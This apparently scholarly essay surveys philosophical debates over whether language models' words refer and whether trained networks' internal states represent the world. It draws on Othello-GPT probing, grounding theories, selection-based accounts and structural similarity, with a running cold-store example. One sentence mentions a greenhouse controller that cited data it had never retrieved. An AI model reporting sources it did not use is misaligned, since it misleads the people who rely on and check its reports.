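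Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism. They point out that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds, and ask what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. They also ask what "here" could refer to in a language model's output, since the model has no location in the relevant sense. More fundamentally, they agree with the philosopher Peter Strawson that words do not refer, and that people refer by using them. On this internalist view, a word is more like an instruction to the hearer's mind, and Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same data.

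The point about scope is fair, but it doesn't apply to most of the words in a cold-store log, such as "Cold Room 2", "compressor" and "refrigerant", which are the kind that causal theories explain best. The wider internalist claim is harder to assess, because it would also change the account of human speech. One of Baggio and Murphy's examples seems to support their opponents' view. They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and they think it obvious that its output would have no philosophical significance, however fluent. If they are right, two models could produce the same text but only one model's text would have philosophical significance, because of the history of the data each was trained on.

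Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with saying that a model's words have no connection with the world. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography refers to nobody, we cannot say that the biography's false claims about him are false. They suggest that a model's text can have electrons as its subject matter, although neither the model nor its words refer to them. People could then check the text for truth, which is most of what users need.

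### Whether reference needs the speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and other attitudes, and that language models do not have these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settled the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation. They then extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could have infinitely many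 meanings and a speaker has to single out one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" means one thing in British English and another in Canadian English.

The intentions they have in mind are modest. Sita doesn't need to reflect on conventions, only to say "bat" because she is thinking of a flying mammal. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that something like this may be necessary, but they warn against asking more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without a clear idea of what a speech community is.

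Much therefore depends on the second premise, for which Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons. The software that splits text into tokens does so by frequency, not meaning, and gives "bat" the same code whichever sense the writer meant. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks the data as language. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if the model has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens.

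The claim about "bat" is true only of the model's input, before attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. That weakens the argument but does not refute it, because separating two uses of "bat" is not the same as having a state about animals. The claim about training has the form of the redescription fallacy, since it infers what a system can do from what its training rewarded.

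The Sita example is also weaker than it looks when applied to machines. It shows that a speaker's intention overrides the context when the two conflict. If a model has no intentions, nothing overrides the context, and the surrounding sentences might settle which sense of "bat" applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that the surrounding sentences have no meaning either. They explain the usefulness of chatbots by "ersatz meaning": readers interpret the text as if a competent speaker had produced it, and often learn something true.

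### Accounts that do without intentions in the machine

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers should remove from theories of reference the features that are peculiar to human beings. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. On this view, reference does not require attitudes.

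Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model uses one representation for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If most of the training text containing that name is about a famous boxer, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a simple version of the proposal. In a better version, reference might also depend on the source of the information in the current conversation. Staff named Cold Room 2 long after the language agent's training ended, and the agent picks up the name from the log, as Luke picked up "Peano" from one sentence. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that an effect need not represent its cause, which is the problem of the expanding compressor housing.

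Steffen Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) stays closer to Kripke. Koch accepts that something has to secure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. People do this by intending to keep using the name in the same way. He argues that a language model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts do. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, Green (2025) considers this strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. Koch has since defended the Kripkean approach.

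In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler rejects Koch's description of training, saying that the texts supply only data about which words tend to follow which. Wheeler compares a model's relation to its training texts to that of someone who counts how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what Kant meant. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence. The comparison is also doubtful, because a count of "and" discards nearly everything about how philosophers use words, while a model that predicts text well has to preserve a great deal of how people use "Peano". Koch's account requires that this use carry over to the model, regardless of which calculations are involved. It is still an open question whether matching people's use of a name amounts to continuing it.

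A more general approach is to ask separately how a mental state comes to be about something and how a piece of language does, since these questions tend to get mixed up in the dispute. Speakers' intentions may have been necessary to set up the conventions of English, but that does not mean each later use of a word needs an intention behind it, because the word belongs to a system that already has meaning. Two theories of language can support this approach.

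Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a name from its consumers. Producers deal with the named person directly and add to the information the community associates with the name, while consumers only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model might be a consumer of every name it uses. This would explain how its words could refer even though it depends on people for the connection. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, so anyone who applies his theory to models without intentions has to drop that condition.

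Ruth Millikan explains a word's meaning by its function. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use has its meaning because it belongs to this line of reproduction. The use doesn't need an accompanying mental state. A model's "water" arguably belongs to the line because the model learned from patterns that the word's usefulness produced, whereas an ant trail that spells "water" does not, because the word's usefulness didn't help produce it. Neither theory easily settles which meaning an ambiguous word has in a model's output, though some philosophers hold that later conversation can help settle it.

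### Libraries and new names

Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops the comparison into a position it calls bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are technologies for transmitting culture and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, any meaning in their output must come from meaning people have already produced.

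In the simplest case, a page of a biography blows into a faulty copier, and the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to copy it. Language models are a harder case because they write sentences that don't appear in their training text. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, since the program copies a meaningful name and reliably preserves the structure of the sentence. They think language models do something similar on a larger scale, copying words and combining them in a way that depends on whether the training text was intelligible, so that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

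Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond to statistics, not to intelligibility. If English words had the same patterns but completely different meanings, training would produce the same model. This seems right, but it is also true of photocopiers. If the words on a page changed meaning while the ink stayed the same, the copier would produce the same copy, and the copy would have the new meaning. They accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their stronger point is that a copier preserves the text it receives, while a model composes new text, and it is less clear what preserving meaning involves when the text is new.

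Lederman and Mahowald then present a difficulty for bibliotechnism that they call the novel reference problem. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the name was new, as the task required, nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier reference to copy. They also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text can have referred to them.

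The same thing could happen in the cold store. Suppose the language agent notices that the temperature rises slowly on certain nights, which nobody else has noticed. It labels the fault "Drift A" in its notes and later writes that Drift A has returned. A library could not contain a name for this fault, because nobody had noticed it before the agent did.

A defender of the library view might say that the new name abbreviates a description. "Committee of Public Safety" and "Thermidorian Reaction" already refer, and together with the other facts they may single out one man. This would explain why the text seems to be about Robespierre, but not what makes "Marion Starlight" a name for him. In the standard account, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. So the defender must either find a person who has that intention or explain how a name can begin without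 it.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where human intentions might enter:

- **Feedback in training.** People's ratings may align a model's words with human purposes. But models that have not gone through this stage also produce apparently meaningful text.
- **The user's prompt.** The user may intend whatever name appears to refer to the person described. But the same prompt could come from a random process, and the output would seem just as meaningful.
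- **The reader.** A reader's interpretation may supply the reference. But if a species of frog evolved to croak a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, and the croak would still not be an English word.
- **The designers.** They may have a general intention that covers names nobody has thought of yet.

The remaining option is that the model itself has the intention. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that interpretationists can already make a case that language models meet this standard, and that novel reference adds some evidence for it. This evidence is modest, partly because it relies on the judgement that the new names really refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy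 with a defender of the library view who denies this but accepts that most of a model's text is meaningful. The text in the Robespierre example also doesn't show that the model had settled on him before it wrote the description. "Drift A" would be a better test, because the agent could keep using the name as new readings arrived.

### What designers can supply

Designers' intentions could cover new cases, as they do with a thermometer. It may display a temperature that nobody has ever had in mind, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the thermometer's makers intended every reading to stand for the temperature it indicates. Lederman and Mahowald accept this about thermometers but doubt that it extends to language models. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built an identical model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's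 new names referred to anything.

Wheeler thinks designers' intentions explain how a machine's words can refer. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank sends an automatic message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The form that a customer once filled in, together with the general intentions of programmers and staff, determines which one. Similarly, Wheeler says, designers built ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, and when they succeed, its sentences can be true or false. On his view, an exact duplicate that came together by accident would produce no truths.

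The two identical models are less of a problem for this view than they first appear. The states of Dennett's soft-drink machine changed meaning when it moved to Panama, although nothing inside it changed. Anyone who accepts that should not be surprised if purpose makes a difference here too. But if the agent's words refer because a hospital installed it to report on the cold store, their meaning is derived, like the meaning of a logbook. So someone who believes that people supply all the meaning in a machine can accept everything Wheeler says.

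### Referring without aiming

Even if a language model's words refer to things in the world, the question of whether the model intends anything would remain open. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and they deliberately set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. If a manager writes "Keep Cold Room 2 below 8 °C" and photocopies the note, every copy refers to the room and states a goal for it, but the photocopier does not have that goal.

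A language agent differs from a copier because its text can trigger commands. But it could write "I will keep Cold Room 2 below 8 °C", and every word could refer correctly, even if nothing inside it adjusted the compressor to keep the room that cold. When the greenhouse controller cited data it had never retrieved, its words referred to real measurements that could not have guided its heater setting. A system can also aim at an outcome without using words. If the reinforcement learner has the goal of keeping the vaccines cold, that goal comes from how its internal states respond to the room and control the compressor, and no chain of human speech could have supplied it.

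## What a trained network's internal states are about

A neural network trained to control a compressor takes in a thermometer reading and puts out a power setting. In between, it computes many other numbers, called activations. These change with the input, while the weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay the same after training. An engineer knows what the input and output stand for because she connected the thermometer and the compressor, but nobody decided what the activations stand for. If one of them is about an open door, neither a convention nor the history of a word made it so.

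Many philosophers try to explain this kind of content through relations that hold whether or not anyone interprets the state. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, combines two such relations and applies them to language models. To have this content, a state must carry information about something in the world, and some process must have selected it for carrying that information.

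### Information and the problem of error

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Dretske held that a state $r$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if, given certain background conditions $k$, it makes $p$ certain:

$$P(p \mid r, k) = 1$$

If the probe is dry and the cable is sound, a reading of 8.7 carries the information that the probe is at 8.7 °C. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of $p$, so that $P(p \mid r) > P(p)$.

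Meeting either definition is not enough to give a state content, because every effect carries information about its cause. Even the length of the compressor's housing, which expands with heat, carries information about the room's temperature. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, adds that a system must exploit the information, meaning that it uses the state because of what the state indicates. The controller uses the thermometer's voltage in this way, but nothing in the store uses the length of the housing.

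This requirement excludes the housing but doesn't explain error. The thermometer with ice around it reads 5 °C when the vaccines are at 11 °C. On Dretske's definition, the reading can't carry the information that the vaccines are at 5 °C, because that is false. It carries only the information that either the vaccines are at 5 °C or something is wrong with the probe. If the reading's content were just the information it carries, it would always be correct. The weaker definition allows a state to carry false information. But a reading of 5 °C may also make it more probable that the compressor has been running, and nothing in the definition picks out the vaccines' temperature as what the reading is supposed to match.

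Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of a learning period, and can be wrong after that. Fodor rejected the idea of a separate learning period and proposed a different test. Both a zebra and a cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but painted mules would not cause the thought if zebras didn't, whereas zebras would still cause it if painted mules didn't. By this test, the thought is about zebras, and having it in response to a mule is a mistake. The test doesn't depend on a state's history, but it is hard to apply to a state that has always responded to both zebras and painted mules, since it isn't obvious what makes one connection depend on the other.

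### What selection adds

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and this explains why animals still have hearts. A diseased heart keeps this function even though it performs it badly, whereas a stone isn't failing when it doesn't pump blood, because it has no such function.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Shea use functions of this kind to explain how a state can misrepresent. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Natural selection kept these cells because their activity carried information about edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn, and the cells can respond even though there is no edge. Their function is still to indicate edges, so they misrepresent.

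On this account, an animal's internal state could be about predators even if it were wrong most of the time, because the occasions when it was right explain why selection preserved it. An animal loses little by running from a shadow but may die if it ignores a predator, so selection can favour a state that gives many false alarms.

A history of selection doesn't always settle exactly what a state represents. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and selection favoured toads with these states because they caught more flies. Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving objects, but someone could use the same history to argue that they represent food.

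Learning can also be a form of selection. Suppose that a reinforcement learner for the cold store develops an activation that rises when someone leaves the door open, and that it responds by increasing the power early. Training strengthens the weights that produce this activation because early cooling brings higher rewards. On a selection-based theory, the activation now has the function of indicating an open door. If a delivery of warm boxes raises it while the door is shut, it misrepresents the door, even if no engineer knows that it exists. (If warm deliveries were also common in training, its function may instead be to indicate any sudden gain of heat, and then it is correct.)

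### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's question was about symbols, but language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transform them according to their numerical values alone. The vector grounding problem is how such vectors could be about things in the world without depending on people's interpretations. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that discussions of it confuse five relations that researchers call grounding:

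- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it represents, as "Paris" is connected to the city.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to sensory and motor representations in the same system. The representation of "football" might be linked to representations of kicking and of the sight of a pitch.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words or concepts, as when someone learns that bachelors are unmarried men.
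- **Communicative grounding** is the process by which people in a conversation reach a shared understanding of what someone has said.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to a store of knowledge. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, consulted a collection of rules and facts about blood infections.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations only to more representations. Linking the word "football" to a representation of kicking doesn't explain what makes that representation about kicking. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they support. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

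In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still argues that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to their referents, and that grounding through verbal descriptions depends on such direct grounding.

In the first version of the vector grounding paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine a brain implant that perfectly records everything that enters a person's senses and every command sent to their muscles. Millions of people receive one at birth. Engineers then cut the recordings into short clips and train a network, the S-model, to predict each clip from the ones before it. The trained network can continue any recording, and nobody can tell the result from a real one. It has rich internal links between words, sights, sounds and movements, so its sensorimotor grounding is as good as possible. Yet like a language model, it has only learned to predict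 the next item in records that people produced, and has never dealt with the things themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding does not guarantee referential grounding, although they accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does.

The sensorigraph shows that adding pictures and sounds to the training data doesn't settle the original question. It is less effective against Harnad, because the S-model learns from recordings of other people's senses and has no senses of its own. It also can't show that a stream of signals is unable to support reference, since each person's brain received the same stream that the implant recorded. But the brain also sent the commands and learned from their success or failure, while the S-model only had to match the record.

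### Fine-tuning as selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models easily satisfy the requirement about information. People write about things they have seen, measured or heard about, so facts about the world affect what they write, and training on that writing affects a model's internal states. The chain is indirect, but most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have said or written. The main difference is that a model trained only on text depends on such chains for everything.

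The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because the immediate task of a language model is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function and ask whether training also gives its states an ultimate function that concerns the world. Their main argument relies on posttraining, when developers fine-tune the model on people's preferences. In a simplified case where the judges care only about accuracy, it goes like this:

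1. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one that is more accurate.
2. Training adjusts the model to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected answers less probable.
3. Some internal states help the model give accurate answers because they carry information about the relevant facts, and training preserves them for this reason.
4. A state that persists because it carries information about something has the function of carrying that information.
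5. So some of the model's states have the function of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent the world when they get it wrong.

For example, a model that answers questions about vaccine storage might have a state that distinguishes vaccines damaged by freezing from other vaccines. If training preserved the state because this distinction made the model's answers correct, the state is about vaccines, whatever people reading the answers think. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything, has a mind or is conscious.

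Their account implies that neither a body nor several kinds of input is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. A model that accepts images may have learned only about patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their 2026 reflections on the paper that attaching a language model to a robot gives it no new ability to refer if a separate subsystem controls the movement. They contrast this with recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's own joints and records of its actions. In these systems, training preserves some states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed.

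The cold store's controllers differ in the same way. Connecting a trained language model to the thermometer gives its states a new source of information, but doesn't change the history that shaped them. For a reinforcement learner trained on the store, that history involves the room, though the learner may never have processed a word. This account improves on the original robot reply to Searle by specifying which causal connections matter and why.

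### Othello-GPT

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Their evidence comes from models trained on board games. In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Li and colleagues used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

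To find out how, the researchers trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from Othello-GPT's activations alone whether a given square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but the model might still not represent the board. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from that list.

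So the researchers let the model process a game, edited the activations that a probe associated with one square to indicate a different colour, and let the model continue. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, and some would have been illegal on the real one. The technique also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model itself uses the states the probes found.

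Later work both confirmed and qualified this result. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black and white. Lin and colleagues (2024) suggested that Othello-GPT works out its next move from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. This casts doubt on how well it represents the rules of the game, but not on whether it represents the board. Vafa and colleagues (2024) developed stricter tests of whether a model represents its domain coherently, and found that models could do well on the existing tests but badly on the new ones, including tests of their maps of a city.

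Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained to predict tokens can only have states about tokens. It is weaker evidence that such a model can have states about the physical world. The list of moves completely determines the board, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar. But a log of thermometer readings does not determine the temperature of the vaccines, because ice on the probe could produce the same log.

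Other experiments come closer to that situation. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences from artificial processes whose hidden states could be inferred only probabilistically from the sequence. The networks' activations formed patterns that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) probed Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recovered the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, answered questions, and found that it used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and handled the particular language separately. A feature that responds to the same concept in three languages is hard to interpret as representing an English word.

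### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from different theories of representation, without choosing between the theories, and argue that language models satisfy all of them. Othello-GPT provides evidence for the first two conditions, which are that internal states carry information and cause the system's behaviour.

The third condition, from Fodor, is that representations interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence on whether language models meet it is mixed. Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 short stories about makeshift objects, such as a bundle of cloth on a stick that someone made to wipe up a spill, and asked whether the object was a mop. Its answers, like people's, depended more on the object's structure and use than on why someone had made it. But the researchers examined only its answers, and they were reluctant to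 conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of mops. Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures. Models that learned a fact in the form "A is B" often could not state that B is A, and GPT-4o failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what two people know about a birthday.

The fourth condition, from structural theories, is that relations between internal states mirror relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies of colours and directions, but accept that mirroring alone would not determine what a state refers to.

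The last condition is a history of selection. Mutations in evolution are random, while training changes weights in the direction that reduces the model's error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant, since both processes keep what works and provide a standard by which a state can succeed or fail. This seems to answer anyone who insists on random variation, but it does not settle what training selects states to do.

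### Truth, prediction and approval

According to the third premise of the fine-tuning argument, training preserves some states because they carry information about the facts. But the facts affect training only through the judges' choices. If most of the judges wrongly believe that freezing never harms vaccines, training will strengthen whatever makes the model agree with them, and a state that tracked their opinions would do better than one that tracked the effects of freezing. When the judges are right, both states do equally well. So a critic can always say that the selected states represent what people approve of and not what is true.

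A similar objection applies to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. They add that the objection would also apply to human minds. Evolution favoured animals that left offspring, whether or not their visual cells were accurate. The cells still have the function of indicating edges, because accurate vision helped animals survive.

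This reply shows that selection for one thing can produce states about another, but not that this happens whenever judges approve of an answer. The argument is strongest when judges look up the facts before choosing, because the facts then help to explain which answers they prefer. It is weakest when they go by how confident an answer sounds. It is also stronger when success doesn't depend on opinion, as when a program passes or fails a test. So fine-tuning probably gives some states functions that concern the world, but calling a stage of training "fine-tuning for accuracy" doesn't establish which ones.

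### Whether a simple controller has content too

Wojciech Kryszak raised a different problem in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's reflections. Factories use millions of PID controllers, simple feedback devices that calculate a command from the present error, the total of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers adjust them until they control the equipment successfully. Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller if a useful history of adjustment is enough for content.

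In a cold store with a steady heat leak, a controller's running total of past errors settles at the value that produces enough cooling to cancel the leak. If nothing else changes, that value carries information about the size of the leak. Engineers don't choose the value, but they include the running total because it compensates for steady disturbances like this one. By the standard of information and selection, the value may well be about the heat entering the store.

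One response is that the PID controller's functions come from its engineers' intentions, so its content is derived. But people also decide what counts as success when they train a language model, so by this reasoning the model's content would be derived too. Another response is to accept that the simple controller has a little content. Goldstein and Levinstein take a similar view of Roombas (robot vacuum cleaners), which they think may satisfy some of their conditions to a degree. They think language models satisfy them to a much higher degree.

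The second response is more plausible, because on these theories a machine can have states with content without having a mind. A PID controller has only one or two states that could have content, and they affect one command in a fixed way. Othello-GPT has states for the board's 64 squares, which it combines to predict moves in games it has never seen. But if even a PID controller has states about the store, having such states is only a small part of what a machine needs to intend anything there.

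### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought Swampman could not mean anything by the word "house", because he had never learned the word, and could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them.

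Swampman has no history of selection either, so on a strict selection-based theory none of his states is about anything. Many people find this implausible, since he behaves exactly as Davidson would have. Similarly, suppose a faulty computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of Othello-GPT. The researchers' probes would recover the board from this network as accurately as from the trained one, and their edits would change its moves in the same way. Yet on the selection-based theory, only the trained network represents the board.

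Some defenders of the theory accept this conclusion. They can point out that the trained network succeeds because training kept the states that worked, while the random network succeeds by coincidence. They can add that if learning counts as selection, Swampman will acquire contents as he learns from his new surroundings, but the random network will not unless someone trains it further. Ordinary copies of a trained network differ from the random network because their weights result from the original's training.

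Anyone who thinks that Swampman has thoughts from the start has to base content on something other than history, such as what a system can do now or the pattern of dependence that Fodor described. On such a theory, training would be evidence that a network's states have content but would not be part of what gives them that content. The case makes little difference to actual controllers, which engineers produce deliberately, but it does count against treating a history of selection as the only possible source of content.

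### What kind of content a network could have

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that training on text connects a model's states to the world, but objects to the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. We judge that another person's word "Paris" refers to Paris from the way they answer questions, distinguish the French city from the one in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation, because we can't inspect their thoughts to see whether the word is attached to the city. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the whole structure of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses behind these abilities.

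On Rhee's account, people's dealings with the world leave traces in language, and training turns these traces into relations between numbers. The profile of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is spread across many weights and activations rather than held in a single number. These weights and activations may also serve other profiles, and the context determines which parts of a profile become active. Rhee cites features that respond to particular people or places as indirect evidence. Any reference a model has is "derivative" because it comes from people's dealings with the world, not the model's own.

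Rhee's claim is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that a model's states can have intrinsic meaning. By intrinsic they mean only that the content does not depend on anyone's interpretation. They accept that the model acquired it through people, as most of us acquired our thoughts about uranium. So a state can be derivative in Rhee's sense without having derived intentionality. Rhee's claim concerns only models that learn from language. If the reinforcement learner has an activation about the door, no human description of doors helped to produce it.

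Content that comes from training may not correspond to human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 reflections that a network may divide the world in whatever way helped it to predict, earn rewards or control something. Othello-GPT's division of discs into "mine" and "yours" is a mild example. A cold-store controller might have a state that combines the time of day, the rate of warming and the time since the last command, but no state for the temperature of the vaccines or for an open door. The combined state could be about the store even if no English phrase expressed its content.

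Another question is whether a language agent's content belongs to the model, its notes or the whole loop. One example is an agent that calls a new fault "Drift A" in its notes. Training ended before the fault appeared, so it cannot have selected any state for carrying information about it. Millikan's theory allows for new contents. A honeybee's dance can indicate a newly found patch of flowers because selection favoured the general system by which dances correspond to locations. Training may similarly have favoured a general ability to use names that first appear in the text. If so, the agent's states can be about Drift A when it reads its notes, provided that the ability was selected for keeping track of things and not only for producing text that looks consistent.

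## Whether structure alone can fix what numbers stand for

Structural theories of representation compare a system's internal states to the marks on a map. If the distances between a neural network's vectors mirror the relations among colours, or among the rooms of a cold store, perhaps that mirroring makes the vectors about colours or rooms. This would be the most direct reply to premise 2 of the numbers-only argument, because a system would need only numbers in the right arrangement to represent things.

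Two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members so that a relation $R$ holds in one collection exactly when a corresponding relation $S$ holds between the partners in the other:

$$R(x, y) \iff S(f(x), f(y))$$

Here $f$ maps each member to its partner. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. Real networks only approximate one, so researchers measure how close the approximation is.

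### Colours and compass points

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) measured how similar three text-only language models' vectors for 18 common colour words were. They compared these similarities with the ones in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. When they put the words into matching sentences, such as "the skirt is red", the best layer of BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB. Ignoring ties, the two rankings matched on about 62% of comparisons between similarities, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained.

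They also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB coordinates and tested it on colour samples they had held back. For BERT, the map explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to scrambled colours. This was a limited test, because people had described the held-back samples with the same 18 words. The vectors do contain colour structure, but simple counts of which words appear near each colour word also scored between 70 and 72 points, so much of that structure can be recovered from elementary statistics about text.

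Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could extend such a structure to new cases. They prompted GPT-3 with grids of zeros, each containing a single 1 and labelled with a direction, such as "northeast", according to where the 1 was. The examples covered only one part of the compass, and the test grids came from the rest. A similar task used colour names and their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen.

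GPT-3 might have memorised such pairings from the web, so Patel and Pavlick repeated the tests in altered worlds. In a rotated world, "north" might label a 1 on the eastern side and "east" a 1 on the southern side, which keeps the relations between directions intact. In a random world, they assigned the labels arbitrarily. GPT-3 gave the right label for directions and colours missing from its examples this often:

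| | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", and the much smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions. Still, GPT-3 evidently had a usable structure of directions. Goldstein and Levinstein take its success in rotated worlds as a sign that this structure is stable. But the structure fitted a world rotated by 90 degrees as well as it fitted the real one, and only the examples in the prompt determined its orientation. If GPT-3 had only the relations among its direction words, nothing would make "north" refer to north rather than east.

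### Whether different networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Such convergence would suggest that the structure comes from the world rather than from quirks of English or a training method.

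Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity give higher scores to wide networks and networks with many layers, even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with matching texts. The correction lowered the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

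*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast isn't really between local and global structure. The researchers joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models agreed more about which items were linked, even after the correction. Agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. So the models seem to converge much more on which items are related than on the exact distances between them.

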